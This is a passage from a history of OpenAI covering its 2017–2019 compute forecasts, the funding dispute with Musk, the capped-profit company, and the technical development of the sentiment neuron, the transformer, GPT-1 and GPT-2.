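2. Until recently, nobody could speed up a single large experiment by adding machines. Google's clusters only let it run more experiments, so a university group could still compete.
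3. Several groups had now learned to combine hundreds of graphics processors (GPUs) and hundreds of ordinary processors. An experiment could be 100 times bigger than on one machine and take about as long.
4. The smallest cluster with which a laboratory could compete had therefore become 10 to 100 times larger.
5. OpenAI needed ten times as many GPUs within one or two months.

In July he also wrote that breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took 7 to 10 days to train. If an experiment takes longer, people lose track of what they were doing, and if it takes less time, they use a bigger model. The speed of the hardware therefore limits what anyone can discover. He compared this to physics, where cleverness can't make up for a particle accelerator that is too small.

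He wanted to go from 600 GPUs to 5,000 as soon as possible. This would cost at most $12 million, or about $2,700 per added GPU, plus $5–6 million in running costs over the next year. By his estimate, Google Brain had around 100,000 GPUs and Facebook's laboratory 15,000 to 20,000, so OpenAI would still have had only a twentieth as many as Google Brain. Spending would then have to grow exponentially, but he had "reason to believe" that AGI would ultimately need less than $10 billion in hardware. He did not explain in the email how he arrived at that figure.

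The third step has the best support. Facebook had just trained an image-recognition network on 256 GPUs with almost no loss of efficiency, and OpenAI's own Dota program kept improving as the team added processors. The 95% in the first step is a guess, and one of Sutskever's examples counts against it. He pointed out that Google had used about a hundred times the normal compute to find a better design for an image classifier, but a search like that consists of many small experiments. In one such Google project, researchers trained 12,800 separate networks.

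The rule about 7 to 10 days has not held up well either. OpenAI Five trained for ten months. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training times for the leading language models have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and on that trend they would reach nine months by around 2027.

The first step mattered most for basic research, because small groups with different tastes run many small experiments, and Sutskever now considered that use of a cluster nearly worthless. For the full game of Dota, he already planned to run fewer experiments, each at least ten times larger.

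Yet he also wrote in the July email that OpenAI was "still missing several key ideas". Nobody knew how to make a system use its understanding of one thing to learn another, be curious, discover deep causes as a scientist does, or cope with unfamiliar situations. These are questions for basic research and resemble the ones he had listed in 2016, but he now wrote that, given enough hardware to run the relevant experiments in 7 to 10 days, "history indicates that the right algorithms will be found". Hardware had become essential, though he still wanted more people to try out ideas and planned for a staff of 200 by January 2020.

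Musk answered the June email the next morning. He wanted to find "the least expensive way to ensure compute power is not a constraint".

### How the forecasts turned out

Sutskever attached dates to several of his predictions, which makes it possible to check them.

| Forecast of July 2017 | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A complete solution to adversarial examples (images designed to fool a network) | end of August 2017 | Still unsolved |
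| Robotics "completely solved" | July 2020 | Still unsolved |
| AI proves a long-standing unproven theorem | July 2020 | Five or six years late |
| AI consistently wins programming competitions | July 2020 | About five years late |
| Convincing chatbots, though none that passes for human in a Turing test | July 2020 | Roughly right |
| Deep-learning hardware becomes ten times faster every year | 2021–2022 | Much too fast |

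The predictions were poor on timing and better on direction. AI did succeed at proving theorems and at programming contests, which few people in 2017 would have expected. The failed predictions mostly involve problems where a system has to cope with the physical world or with someone trying to trick it. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the improvement in chip performance per dollar at 49% a year since 2023. That is a later period than the one Sutskever had in mind, but the rate is far below tenfold annual growth, which would be 900%.

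The $10 billion estimate is harder to judge because people disagree about what would count as AGI, but it looks low. Epoch AI reports that the world's capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, about a hundred times Sutskever's figure, although much of the hardware serves users instead of training new models.

These forecasts were also part of a request for money to a donor who liked bold plans. Sutskever may have believed them all, but a reader in 2017 could hardly tell which parts of the email rested on evidence, such as the Facebook result, and which rested on hope.

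### Karpathy's version

Karpathy made a starker case in an email to Musk on 31 January 2018. He suspected that compute would be necessary for AGI "and possibly even sufficient". He wrote that the core algorithms had hardly changed since the 1990s and that progress came mainly from compute, data and infrastructure.

Karpathy also argued that OpenAI might be helping Google "for free" by publishing its ideas, because anyone can copy an algorithm from a paper almost immediately, but only a rich company can run it at full scale. DeepMind had spent about $250 million in 2016, not counting compute, and its parent company, Alphabet, had earned around $20 billion. OpenAI was burning cash, and he did not think its funding could ever reach that level.

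This is a more serious objection to the algorithms team's kind of work than anything in Sutskever's emails. Google was free to use weight normalization and PPO from the day they were published. Wide adoption of a method was a success if OpenAI's purpose was to spread the benefits of AI, but it also helped competitors, which was a problem if OpenAI had to reach AGI before Google. By early 2018, Musk and the other leaders were mostly reasoning as if OpenAI had to get there first.

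Karpathy proposed that OpenAI "attach to Tesla as its cash cow", a phrase OpenAI quoted in its first public reply to Musk's lawsuit. OpenAI would help Tesla finish its self-driving system within two or three years, and car sales would then pay for the research. Karpathy ran Tesla's self-driving programme, so he was not a neutral judge of the plan, and full self-driving took much longer than he expected. He also warned that becoming an independent for-profit company would distract OpenAI from research and might give investors too much influence.

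### "AI and compute"

OpenAI made the argument publicly on 16 May 2018 in *AI and compute*. Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez estimated how much compute researchers had used to train well-known systems since 2012. They measured it in petaflop/s-days, the unit also used for OpenAI Five.

The calculation for AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012, shows the method. Its creators had trained it on two graphics cards for five to six days. Each card could do at most 0.00158 petaflop/s, and Amodei and Hernandez assumed that it ran at a third of that speed:

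2 × 0.00158 × 5.5 × 0.33 ≈ 0.006 petaflop/s-days

As a check, they counted the operations needed to process one image and multiplied by the number of images and passes. This gave 0.0054, which was close enough because they aimed only to be within a factor of two or three.

AlphaGo Zero, a version of DeepMind's Go program from October 2017, had used 300,000 times as much. Since log₂ 300,000 is about 18.2, compute had doubled about 18 times. At 3.4 months per doubling, the figure in the post, this takes 62 months, roughly the time between the two systems. In one year compute would grow by a factor of 2^(12/3.4), or about 11.5. Under Moore's law, the rule that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, 62 months would have brought only a sixfold increase. (OpenAI says sevenfold, which fits a slightly longer period.) AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline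 AI results* preserves the wording of the post's first version, which gave a doubling time of 3.5 months and used an 18-month version of Moore's law.

Better chips explained only part of the growth. According to Amodei and Hernandez, most of it came from researchers who found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. The growth therefore depended partly on decisions to spend money, so a laboratory that spent more because of the trend would help to continue it.

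They thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would soon stop. The hardware for the largest training runs cost a few million dollars, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware, so they wrote that "absolute limits remain far away". But going from $5 million to $1 trillion is a 200,000-fold increase, or 17.6 doublings. If spending doubled every 3.4 months and chips did not improve, a single training run would need the world's whole annual hardware budget after five years. Two months after the post, Carey (2018) called the growth "astoundingly fast" in *Interpreting AI compute trends* and asked what would happen if it continued.

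In an appendix to the same analysis, which also appears under the heading *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, Amodei and Hernandez listed six important results that had needed very little compute. Two of them, the variational autoencoder and Adam, were Kingma's. The autoencoder took less than 0.0000055 petaflop/s-days, about a quarter of an hour on one of AlexNet's graphics cards, and Adam took less than 0.0007. The Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, took 0.089, about a twenty-thousandth of what AlphaGo Zero used.

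These figures cover only the reported training runs, not what the researchers tried and abandoned. Even so, they fit badly with the idea that 95% of progress comes from big experiments. They also suggest that ideas and compute can partly replace each other. According to OpenAI's *AI and efficiency*, a later companion analysis, the Transformer beat a leading translation system from three years earlier with 61 times less training compute. On the 2018 trend, the field would have needed about 20 months to get the same gain from extra hardware.

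Amodei and Hernandez wrote in their post that more compute seemed to improve results predictably "within many current domains" and often complemented better algorithms. OpenAI's leaders needed a stronger claim, that a laboratory without huge computing resources would become irrelevant, and the post does not establish it.

### Later corrections

Other researchers soon found that the growth had been slower. Alex Lyzhov argued in 2021 that growth had nearly stopped after the post came out. GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, whereas the 3.4-month trend would have implied about 550 times as much.

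For *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), Sevilla, Heim and colleagues collected 123 systems, compared with 15 in the original analysis. They found that training compute had doubled about every six months since 2010. They also thought the systems fell into two groups. Compute grew steadily for most systems, but from late 2015, starting with AlphaGo, a few companies trained models that used around a hundred times more compute than the rest. A single trend line from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero makes this one-off jump look like steady growth. Sevilla and colleagues were not confident that the two groups were distinct, because they had first picked out the large models by eye.

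| Estimate | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | 2012–2018 | 3.4 months | 11.5× | about 200,000× |
| Lyzhov, 2021 | 2018–2020 | over 2 years | under 1.4× | under 6× |
| Sevilla and colleagues, all systems | 2010–2022 | 5.6 months | 4.4× | about 1,700× |
| Sevilla and colleagues, largest systems | 2015–2022 | 9.9 months | 2.3× | about 70× |
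| Epoch AI, leading language models | 2020–2026 | 5.2 months | 5× | about 3,000× |

Small differences in doubling time become enormous differences in compute after five years, so the 2018 figure was a bad basis for long-range planning. But the general expectation of rapid growth was right. Compute for the leading models has grown about fivefold a year, for longer than Amodei and Hernandez were prepared to predict. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year, so a laboratory that wanted to keep up needed rapidly growing funding.

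### The quarrel over a for-profit company

The talks about money began on 13 July 2017, the day after Sutskever's email, when Brockman and Musk discussed merging OpenAI with Cerebras, a start-up designing a new kind of AI chip. Brockman reported afterwards that he and Sutskever agreed with Musk that a non-profit had been right at first but might no longer be. A week later Brockman wrote that OpenAI should become a for-profit research and hardware company in 2018 and, at some unknown date, a government project.

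Musk, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever disagreed about who would control the proposed company. Altman testified in 2026 that Musk first suggested 90% of the shares for himself and later asked for less, but always a majority (Hairsine, 2026, *OpenAI boss Sam Altman says Musk wanted control of company*). A message from September 2017 puts Musk's share at 50–60%. Musk also wanted to be chief executive and to appoint four directors, while the other three would have three seats between them.

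In its summary of the dispute, OpenAI quotes Musk as saying that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but leaves out the rest of his sentence, "but this will change quickly". He expected the board to grow to perhaps sixteen people, which would reduce his influence to a quarter. The summary therefore makes his demand sound more absolute than it was. However, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026), Altman told the jury that Musk would not sign a contract limiting his control to the early period. If Altman's account is right, the others had only Musk's word that his control would be temporary.

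Musk's wealth manager registered a company called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies on 15 September. Five days later Sutskever and Brockman backed out. They wrote to Musk that his terms gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", and that OpenAI existed to prevent an "AGI dictatorship". In the same email they asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him. They also admitted that the prospect of financial return had kept them from raising the issue of control sooner.

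Musk replied within ten minutes that they could start something of their own or continue as a non-profit, but that he would not go on "providing free funding for you to create a startup". Altman wrote that he remained enthusiastic about the non-profit. During the talks, Musk had withheld money and Reid Hoffman had paid for salaries and operations.

Over the next few months, OpenAI's leaders considered several plans but did not agree on one. Musk proposed moving OpenAI into Tesla and promised it a budget of $1 billion there, but the staff did not want to work at Tesla. In January 2018 the leaders considered raising $10 billion through an initial coin offering, a public sale of a new cryptocurrency. Members of the safety team worried about the side effects. Musk at first supported the sale, according to OpenAI, but by the end of the month he was warning that it would destroy OpenAI's credibility.

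On 1 February 2018, Musk forwarded Karpathy's email to Brockman and Sutskever and called it "exactly right". On 20 February he told the staff that he was leaving to pursue AGI at Tesla and that they should try to raise billions of dollars a year in their own way. He kept paying rent on OpenAI's offices until 2020. In December 2018 he wrote that, without a dramatic change, OpenAI's chance of being relevant beside Google was "0%. Not 1%". He added that several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

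### The capped-profit company and Microsoft

Altman had been working on another structure since early 2018. Four or five large companies were interested in investing, and in March that year the plan was to limit their return to 50 times what they put in. OpenAI announced the new company, OpenAI LP, on 11 March 2019, with a limit of 100 times for the first investors. It expected the limit to be lower in later rounds.

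Under this cap, an investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and anything above that would belong to the original non-profit. The cap would matter only if OpenAI became one of the most profitable investments in history, which its leaders considered possible because they expected AGI to create enormous wealth. Otherwise, investors would be in much the same position as shareholders in an ordinary start-up.

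The rules on control probably mattered more at first. The non-profit's board governed the company, and investors and employees had to accept that the Charter, OpenAI's 2018 statement of its mission, came before their financial interests. Only a minority of directors could own a stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

In the announcement, OpenAI gave the growth of compute as the main reason for the change. It expected to need "many billions of dollars" for cloud computing, talented people and supercomputers, and said it had not managed to raise that much as a non-profit. Most of the staff, about 100 people, moved to the new company. Their work was divided into capabilities, safety and policy, with no separate area for basic research. OpenAI said that its day-to-day work would stay the same and that it would develop technology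 rather than commercial products.

Hoffman and the investment firm Khosla Ventures were among the first investors. In July 2019 Microsoft put in $1 billion, more than seven times what the non-profit had ever received in donations. OpenAI agreed to run its work on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, and to make Microsoft its preferred partner for selling technology. In 2016 Musk had refused a deal to promote Microsoft in return for cheap computing. Microsoft and the other backers were unwilling to give billions to a charity, but the for-profit company let them expect a return (Fortune, 2025).

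### Was there another route?

Altman wrote to Musk in 2022 that "we saw no alternative", given how much capital OpenAI needed. The strongest evidence for his claim comes from Musk. In 2017 Musk discussed turning OpenAI into "a B-corp or C-corp or something", meaning a company with a public purpose or an ordinary one, and he had a company registered for it. He told Brockman that donors would "run to the hills" when they heard $10 billion. Musk had also given only a small part of the money he had promised.

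Musk answered in court that he had insisted on an organisation that would support the charity, and that the others had misled him. He could cite Brockman's private notes from 6 November 2017, which OpenAI published at greater length in *The truth Elon left out* (2026). Brockman wrote that they could not tell Musk they were committed to the non-profit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He also wrote that it would be wrong "to steal the non-profit from him" by converting it without him. OpenAI says Brockman was describing a promise he decided not to make. The surrounding notes support this reading, but they also show that he and Sutskever wanted a for-profit company while OpenAI was still a charity funded by donations. Judge Gonzalez Rogers said before the trial that there was "plenty of evidence" of assurances that OpenAI would remain a non-profit (eWeek,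 *Elon Musk’s Lawsuit Over OpenAI’s For-Profit Move Heads to Trial*), but the jury never reached the question.

Musk's support for a for-profit company in 2017 weakens his complaint that any such company betrayed the mission, but it does not prove that OpenAI had no choice. A figure in the same notes suggests that it had one. Brockman estimated that OpenAI would need no more than $150 million for 2018, and added that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster". Donations on that scale may have been possible. Holden Karnofsky, who ran the foundation Open Philanthropy and sat on OpenAI's board, was annoyed by the for-profit plan and might have given more if OpenAI dropped it. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* reports that Altman mentioned $100 million, though Karnofsky had not committed. Brockman and Sutskever believed they could raise hundreds of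 millions in donations, while Altman was sure only of tens of millions. In December 2018, before the new company existed, Altman told Musk that OpenAI had enough money for about two years, "even with aggressive growth".

The non-profit could therefore probably have carried on for some years, but it could not have raised billions a year. Donors had never given it anything close to that. Tesla might have paid, but that would have given Musk the control the others had just refused him. The leaders seem to have explored public money least. Brockman's government project never got beyond a line with two question marks, although OpenAI later urged governments to pay for more academic AI research because compute was becoming expensive.

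OpenAI needed billions of dollars if it was to build AGI before Google, given its leaders' assumptions about compute. The growth of spending since then suggests that they were right about the scale and even underestimated it. A laboratory that aimed to find new methods and give them away could have done a great deal with $100 million a year, as the appendix to Amodei and Hernandez's own analysis implies, but the published emails show no sign that anyone proposed this. By 2017 the leaders took it for granted that OpenAI had to build AGI itself, which made some form of outside investment very hard to avoid. They had more freedom over the 100-fold cap and the choice of Microsoft.

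The capped-profit structure lasted until October 2025, when OpenAI became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a legal duty to consider its stated mission. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the company and owns a stake that OpenAI valued at about $130 billion in January 2026.

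## From small language experiments to GPT-2, 2017–2019

OpenAI's early language research needed only a few graphics cards, at a time when OpenAI's leaders were arguing about how to raise billions of dollars for computers. It would later use most of those computers. The research's main author was Alec Radford, who had worked on image generation at the start-up Indico and joined OpenAI around 2016, according to the encyclopedia entry *Alec Radford*.

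Radford first trained a language model on comments from the discussion site Reddit. The journalist Steven Levy reported in *What Does OpenAI Really Want?*, a 2023 feature for Wired, that the results were disappointing but OpenAI let him continue. Levy interviewed people after ChatGPT had made the work famous, so they may have remembered OpenAI as more patient than it was. Still, the story fits Schulman's account of how the early laboratory worked. According to Brockman, Musk was less patient with the language work.

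### The sentiment neuron

Radford then tried a narrower kind of text, Amazon product reviews. With Rafał Józefowicz and Sutskever, he wanted to know whether a model that only predicts the next character would learn something about meaning as a side effect. Chen and colleagues had raised this possibility a few months earlier.

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, used a recurrent network, then the usual design for text. The network read one character at a time and kept a running summary called the hidden state, a list of 4,096 numbers, or units. At each step it computed a new state from the old one and the latest character, then gave a probability for every possible next character. The researchers trained it on a single pass through 82 million reviews, about 38 billion characters, using Kingma's Adam and the algorithms team's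 weight normalization. Training took a month on four graphics cards.

To find out what the network had learned, the researchers gave it sentences from film reviews and recorded its final state after each one. They then fitted a simple classifier, which multiplies each of the 4,096 numbers in that state by a weight and adds up the results. The classifier was right 91.8% of the time on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a standard test of whether a sentence is positive or negative, beating the previous record of 90.2% from 30 models combined. According to OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), 232 labelled sentences were enough to match that record, whereas earlier systems had trained on 6,920.

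The classifier relied on surprisingly few units, and one of them held nearly all the information about sentiment. Its value rose during praise and fell during complaints. On longer film reviews from the website IMDb, this unit alone classified 92.30% correctly, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units together. When the researchers held the unit at +1 or −1 while the model wrote new reviews, the reviews were mostly favourable or unfavourable, respectively. This showed that the unit influenced what the model wrote as well as tracking sentiment.

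A reviewer's sentiment helps predict the next words, so it makes sense that the model learned to represent it. Radford and his co-authors could not explain why it did so in a single unit. They noted that in 2015 Karpathy and two colleagues had found units that tracked quotation marks and position within a line, and they called their own unit a scaled-up example of the same thing.

The model did badly on text unlike its training data, which consisted only of product reviews. On Yelp reviews of restaurants and other businesses, ten thousand times more labelled examples raised its accuracy by little more than one percentage point, to 95.22%. A simple classifier that counts short sequences of words reached 95.64%. The model was also poor at judging whether two picture captions had similar meanings. Radford and colleagues blamed these results mostly on the narrow training data, and suggested using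 more varied text and a larger, better network. OpenAI followed this advice closely with GPT-1 and GPT-2.

### The transformer

In June 2017, researchers at Google published a network that made it much easier to follow. A recurrent network must compute its states in order, because each one depends on the one before. As *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, training time therefore grows in proportion to the length of the text, however many processors are available. Graphics cards are fast because they do thousands of calculations at once, so computing the states one at a time wastes much of their power.

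Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed the running state and kept only attention, a technique that others had used as an addition to recurrent networks. One attention layer of their transformer works as follows:

1. For each word, the layer computes three lists of numbers, called the query, the key and the value.
2. It multiplies the word's query by the key of every word it may look at, entry by entry, and adds up the products. A high total means that the other word is relevant.
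3. It divides the totals by √d, where d is the length of a key, and converts them into positive weights that add up to 1.
4. The output for the word is the average of all the values, using these weights.

For all words together, this is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where Q, K and V are tables of the queries, keys and values, and softmax is the conversion in step 3. Suppose that d = 4 and a word's query gives totals of 4 and 0 with two other words. Dividing by √4 gives 2 and 0. The weights are e²/(e² + 1) ≈ 0.88 and 1/(e² + 1) ≈ 0.12, so the output is mostly the first word's value. Radford gave VentureBeat the example of a model that reaches the word "mister" and can look back through the document for names likely to follow it. A recurrent network would have had to squeeze those names into its running summary.

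Within a layer, the calculation for one word doesn't depend on the result for the previous word, so the computer can process all the words at once. In a language model, a mask gives later words zero weight so that the network can't use the word it is predicting. The whole passage is known during training, so one pass over 512 words yields 512 predictions. The inverse autoregressive flow had used the same shortcut for images. The model still generates new text one word at a time, as PixelCNN generated images one pixel at a time.

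The disadvantage is that the work of comparing every pair of words grows with the square of the length n. An attention layer needs roughly n² × d operations, where d is now the length of the list that represents each word, compared with n × d² for a recurrent layer. With n = 512 and d = 768, the sizes OpenAI chose for its first transformer, attention needs about two-thirds as many operations. More importantly, it needs a fixed number of sequential steps, while a recurrent layer needs 512.

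Vaswani and colleagues trained their smaller model in 12 hours on eight graphics cards. On English-to-German translation, it scored 27.3 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. The best earlier result was 26.4, from a group of networks that used about 23 times as much compute.

### GPT-1

According to The Algorithmic Bridge, Levy's feature describes Sutskever as seeing the transformer's value immediately. A year later, on 11 June 2018, OpenAI released the model now known as GPT-1, short for "generative pre-training". OpenAI's *Improving language understanding with unsupervised learning* (2018) called it "a combination of two existing ideas", transformers and pretraining. Tim Salimans, who was probably on the algorithms team, was one of its four authors.

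Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, first trained a transformer to predict the next token. A token is a common word or a piece of a rarer one. Training changes the parameters Θ to increase

L₁ = Σ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ)

where uᵢ is the token at position i and k is the number of earlier tokens the model can see. Suppose the text is "the cat sat down", and the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.2, "sat" 0.05 and "down" 0.5. The product is 0.005, and L₁ is its logarithm, −5.30. If a training step doubles the probability of "sat" to 0.1, L₁ rises to −4.61.

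Researchers usually report perplexity, which is e^(−L₁/N) for N predictions. Here it falls from 5.8 to 4.6, so the model ends up about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 4.6 equally likely tokens. GPT-1 reached a perplexity of 18.4 on its training collection, about 7,000 unpublished books, many of them romance, fantasy and adventure novels. OpenAI's researchers chose books because long continuous passages let a model learn connections between distant sentences.

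GPT-1, released in June 2018, had 12 layers and about 117 million parameters. It trained for a month on eight graphics cards, using 0.96 petaflop/s-days of compute by OpenAI's estimate. OpenAI Five, which began training later that June, used about 800 times as much compute.

Radford and colleagues then fine-tuned the model by continuing its training on labelled examples of one task. They added a single layer that turns the last token's 768 numbers into a probability for each label. With two labels, this adds only 1,536 weights. They trained the model to increase L₂ + 0.5 × L₁, where L₂ is the log-probability of the correct labels and L₁ is the next-token prediction objective from pre-training. Three passes through the examples were usually enough.

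Many earlier systems needed a specially designed network for each task. For GPT-1, OpenAI's researchers instead rewrote each task as continuous text. To test whether one sentence followed from another, they joined the two with a separator. For a multiple-choice question, they added each answer to the passage in turn and compared the results.

| Benchmark | Task | Previous best | GPT-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
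| Story Cloze | choose the right ending for a story | 77.6 | 86.5 |
| RACE | answer questions from school exams | 53.3 | 59.0 |
| CoLA | judge whether a sentence is grammatical | 35.0 | 45.4 |
| MultiNLI | decide whether one sentence follows from another | 80.6 | 82.1 |
| SST-2 | decide whether a film review is positive | 93.2 | 91.3 |
| RTE | as MultiNLI, with only 2,490 examples | 61.7 | 56.0 |

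The CoLA figures are correlations multiplied by 100, and the others are percentages correct. GPT-1 set records on 9 of 12 datasets. It missed the record on SST-2, which Scott Gray, Radford and Kingma had set at OpenAI in 2017 with a version of the network trained on reviews in which most connections were missing. That result is the clearest direct link between Kingma, who led the algorithms team, and the language work.

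Radford and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of the method to see how much each contributed. The average score over eight tasks fell from 74.7 to 59.9 without pretraining, and to 69.1 with a recurrent network in place of the transformer. Pretraining therefore seems to have contributed more than the new architecture, although the recurrent network had only one layer and a larger one might have done better. Dropping next-token prediction from fine-tuning raised the average slightly, to 75.0, but hurt results on some of the larger datasets.

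The experiment that mattered most for later work used no fine-tuning. The researchers added "very" to the end of film reviews and checked whether the model gave a higher probability to "positive" or "negative" as the next word. It was right about 80% of the time, and its performance on several such tests improved steadily during pretraining. In an extract from Levy's feature on Longreads, Radford remembers a night at the office when he kept naming things he was sure the model couldn't do, then wrote a quick test for each and found that "it could kind of do x".

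### GPT-2

These improvised tests became the main experiment with GPT-2, which OpenAI announced on 14 February 2019. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) argued that a general system has to model p(output | input, task), because the right output depends on the task as well as the input. A piece of text can contain all three. For example, an English article might quote a French sentence and then translate it, and a model has to be able to translate to predict the whole article well.

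In principle, a model that predicted the next word perfectly would also be perfect at any task that appears in its data. It was unclear whether training could get a model anywhere near perfect prediction. In small preliminary experiments, large models learned several tasks by predicting the next word, but much more slowly than with labelled examples.

The plan required varied text, but the researchers found that automatic collections of web pages contained a lot of gibberish. They used Reddit again, this time as a filter, and collected pages that users had linked to in posts with at least three karma, the site's measure of approval, on the theory that someone had found those pages worth reading. After cleaning, this left 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text. They excluded Wikipedia because several benchmarks draw on it.

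GPT-2's network differed little from GPT's. The researchers moved some normalization steps, enlarged the vocabulary to 50,257 tokens and doubled the context length to 1,024 tokens. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) called GPT-2 "a direct scale-up of GPT", with more than ten times the parameters and data, though OpenAI had put GPT's training books at about 5 gigabytes, which would make the increase in data eightfold. The largest model had 48 layers and 1,542 million parameters. Radford and colleagues also trained three smaller models and tested all four zero-shot, meaning without fine-tuning.

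| Parameters | LAMBADA, % correct | Children's Book Test, % correct | WikiText-103, perplexity | One Billion Word, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 117 million | 46.0 | 87.7 | 37.5 | 75.2 |
| 345 million | 55.5 | 92.4 | 26.4 | 55.7 |
| 762 million | 60.1 | 93.5 | 22.1 | 44.6 |
| 1,542 million | 63.2 | 93.3 | 17.5 | 42.2 |
| Previous best | 59.2 | 85.7 | 18.3 | 21.8 |

LAMBADA asks for the last word of a passage that people can complete only if they have read a good deal of the context. The Children's Book Test asks which of ten words is missing from a sentence, in this case a common noun. The other two columns measure next-word prediction, where lower is better. (OpenAI later gave the smallest model's size as 124 million.)

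GPT-2 set records on seven of eight language-modelling datasets, mostly against systems that had trained on the same dataset. The exception, One Billion Word, consists of shuffled sentences, so a model gains little from using long context. GPT-2 also answered 70.7% of the Winograd Schema Challenge correctly, up from the previous record of 63.7%. The test requires working out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, and people score above 92%. It has only 273 questions, so the improvement is about 19 more correct answers.

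GPT-2's raw score on LAMBADA was 52.7%. It often predicted words that continued the sentence sensibly but didn't end it. The researchers got the higher figure by filtering out very common words, which are seldom the last word of a passage.

The researchers also checked whether GPT-2 had memorised the tests. On average, 3.2% of the eight-token sequences in the test sets also appeared in GPT-2's training data, compared with 5.9% that appeared in the benchmarks' own training sets. Excluding every overlapping LAMBADA example lowered accuracy by 0.3 percentage points. Memorisation probably explains little of GPT-2's performance on these tests.

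It was much weaker when it had to produce an answer:

- **Summaries.** The researchers added "TL;DR:", internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read", after a news article and let the model continue. It scored 21.4 on a measure of overlap with human summaries. Three random sentences from the article scored 21.0, and the first three scored 31.6. Without the hint GPT-2 fell to 15.0, so it had at least learned what "TL;DR:" asks for.
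- **Translation.** It scored 5 BLEU from English into French, slightly worse than replacing words one by one from a dictionary. It reached 11.5 in the other direction, where the best system trained without paired translations scored 33.5. This surprised the researchers, who had removed non-English pages and found only 10 megabytes of French left.
- **Factual questions.** It answered 4.1% of a set of real search questions correctly, while systems that could look things up managed 30–50%. Radford tried 100 of them himself without help and got 14.
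- **Reading comprehension.** It scored 55 out of 100 on CoQA, a test with conversations about a document, against 89 for people. This matched or beat three of four older systems that had trained on more than 127,000 examples. However, it often just answered a "who" question with some name from the document.

Radford and colleagues concluded that GPT-2's zero-shot performance was "still far from use-able" in practice. Its longer writing samples drew more attention than its scores. OpenAI reported that about half the samples on familiar topics such as Brexit were reasonable, but far fewer were on technical topics. Some samples described physically impossible events, such as fires burning under water.

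### What was borrowed and what was new

Almost every component of GPT-1 came from elsewhere, as the GPT-1 paper acknowledged. In 2015, Andrew Dai and Quoc Le of Google pretrained a recurrent language model and then fine-tuned it. Peter Liu and colleagues, also at Google, had already built the version of the transformer that OpenAI used, which keeps only the decoder, the part that generates text.

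The closest predecessor was ULMFiT, which Howard and Ruder introduced in January 2018 in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*. They trained a recurrent model on 103 million words of Wikipedia, adapted it to text from the target task, and then trained it to classify that text. To keep the model from forgetting what it had learned, they used higher learning rates for the later layers and unfroze the layers one at a time. ULMFiT's error rate on IMDb reviews was 4.6%, compared with 7.1% for the network OpenAI had trained on reviews. With 100 labelled reviews, it did as well as a network trained from scratch on ten times as many.

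Five months before GPT-1, Howard and Ruder called language modelling the ideal task for pretraining. They cited OpenAI's sentiment neuron as evidence, so ideas moved both to and from OpenAI. ELMo, also from early 2018, began with a pretrained language model too. *FineText* (2019) describes ELMo as turning the model's internal values into representations of words in their context. Other researchers then fed these representations into networks they had designed for particular tasks, whereas GPT-1 used the pretrained network itself.

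GPT-1 was therefore only modestly original. It showed that one transformer with minor additions could replace a set of specialised designs, on harder tasks than the text classification that Howard and Ruder had tried. Google soon improved on it with BERT, which learns to fill in missing words using the text on both sides. When GPT-2 scored 55 on CoQA, a fine-tuned BERT system was already close to human performance.

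GPT-2 introduced even fewer new techniques. Bryan McCann and colleagues at Salesforce had already written tasks as plain text for a single model, and Liu's Wikipedia-writing model had unexpectedly learned to translate names. Soon after the announcement, a commentary on Zeus News called the results "interesting but not surprising", a step in a direction the whole field was already taking. That is fair to the architecture but understates the experiment. While most of the field was fine-tuning its models, Radford and colleagues tested a single model on many tasks without fine-tuning and showed that larger versions did better on nearly all of them.

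### Basic research or scaling?

The sentiment neuron was basic research. Three people asked an open question about what prediction teaches a network, with no product in mind, and the answer surprised them. But OpenAI also described the work as scaling up an existing model on carefully chosen data. GPT-1 was similar. It established a general method, and many university groups could have paid for the compute it used.

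GPT-2 is harder to classify because its main finding depended on its size. On the factual questions, the smallest model did no better than a baseline that gave the most common answer to each type of question, while the largest got 5.3 times as many right. Someone who tested the idea only on the small model could reasonably have dropped it. This supports Sutskever's 2016 worry about failed small experiments.

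But the history is evidence against his later claim that big experiments bring almost all progress. OpenAI found its most important line of research through small experiments by a few people, including one that had failed, while most of its compute went to Dota. Larger models then made the discovery far more valuable. All four GPT-2 models still underfitted their training data, meaning that they had not learned everything they could from the text, so the obvious next experiment was to train a larger model.

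## Scaling laws, GPT-3 and the concentration of resources, 2018–2021

GPT-2 suggested that a larger language model would perform better, but OpenAI did not know how much better, or how to divide a budget between a bigger network and more text. By mid-2020 its researchers had answered both questions, though their answer about dividing the budget was partly wrong. Some of the groundwork dated from 2017, and Kingma had worked on part of it.

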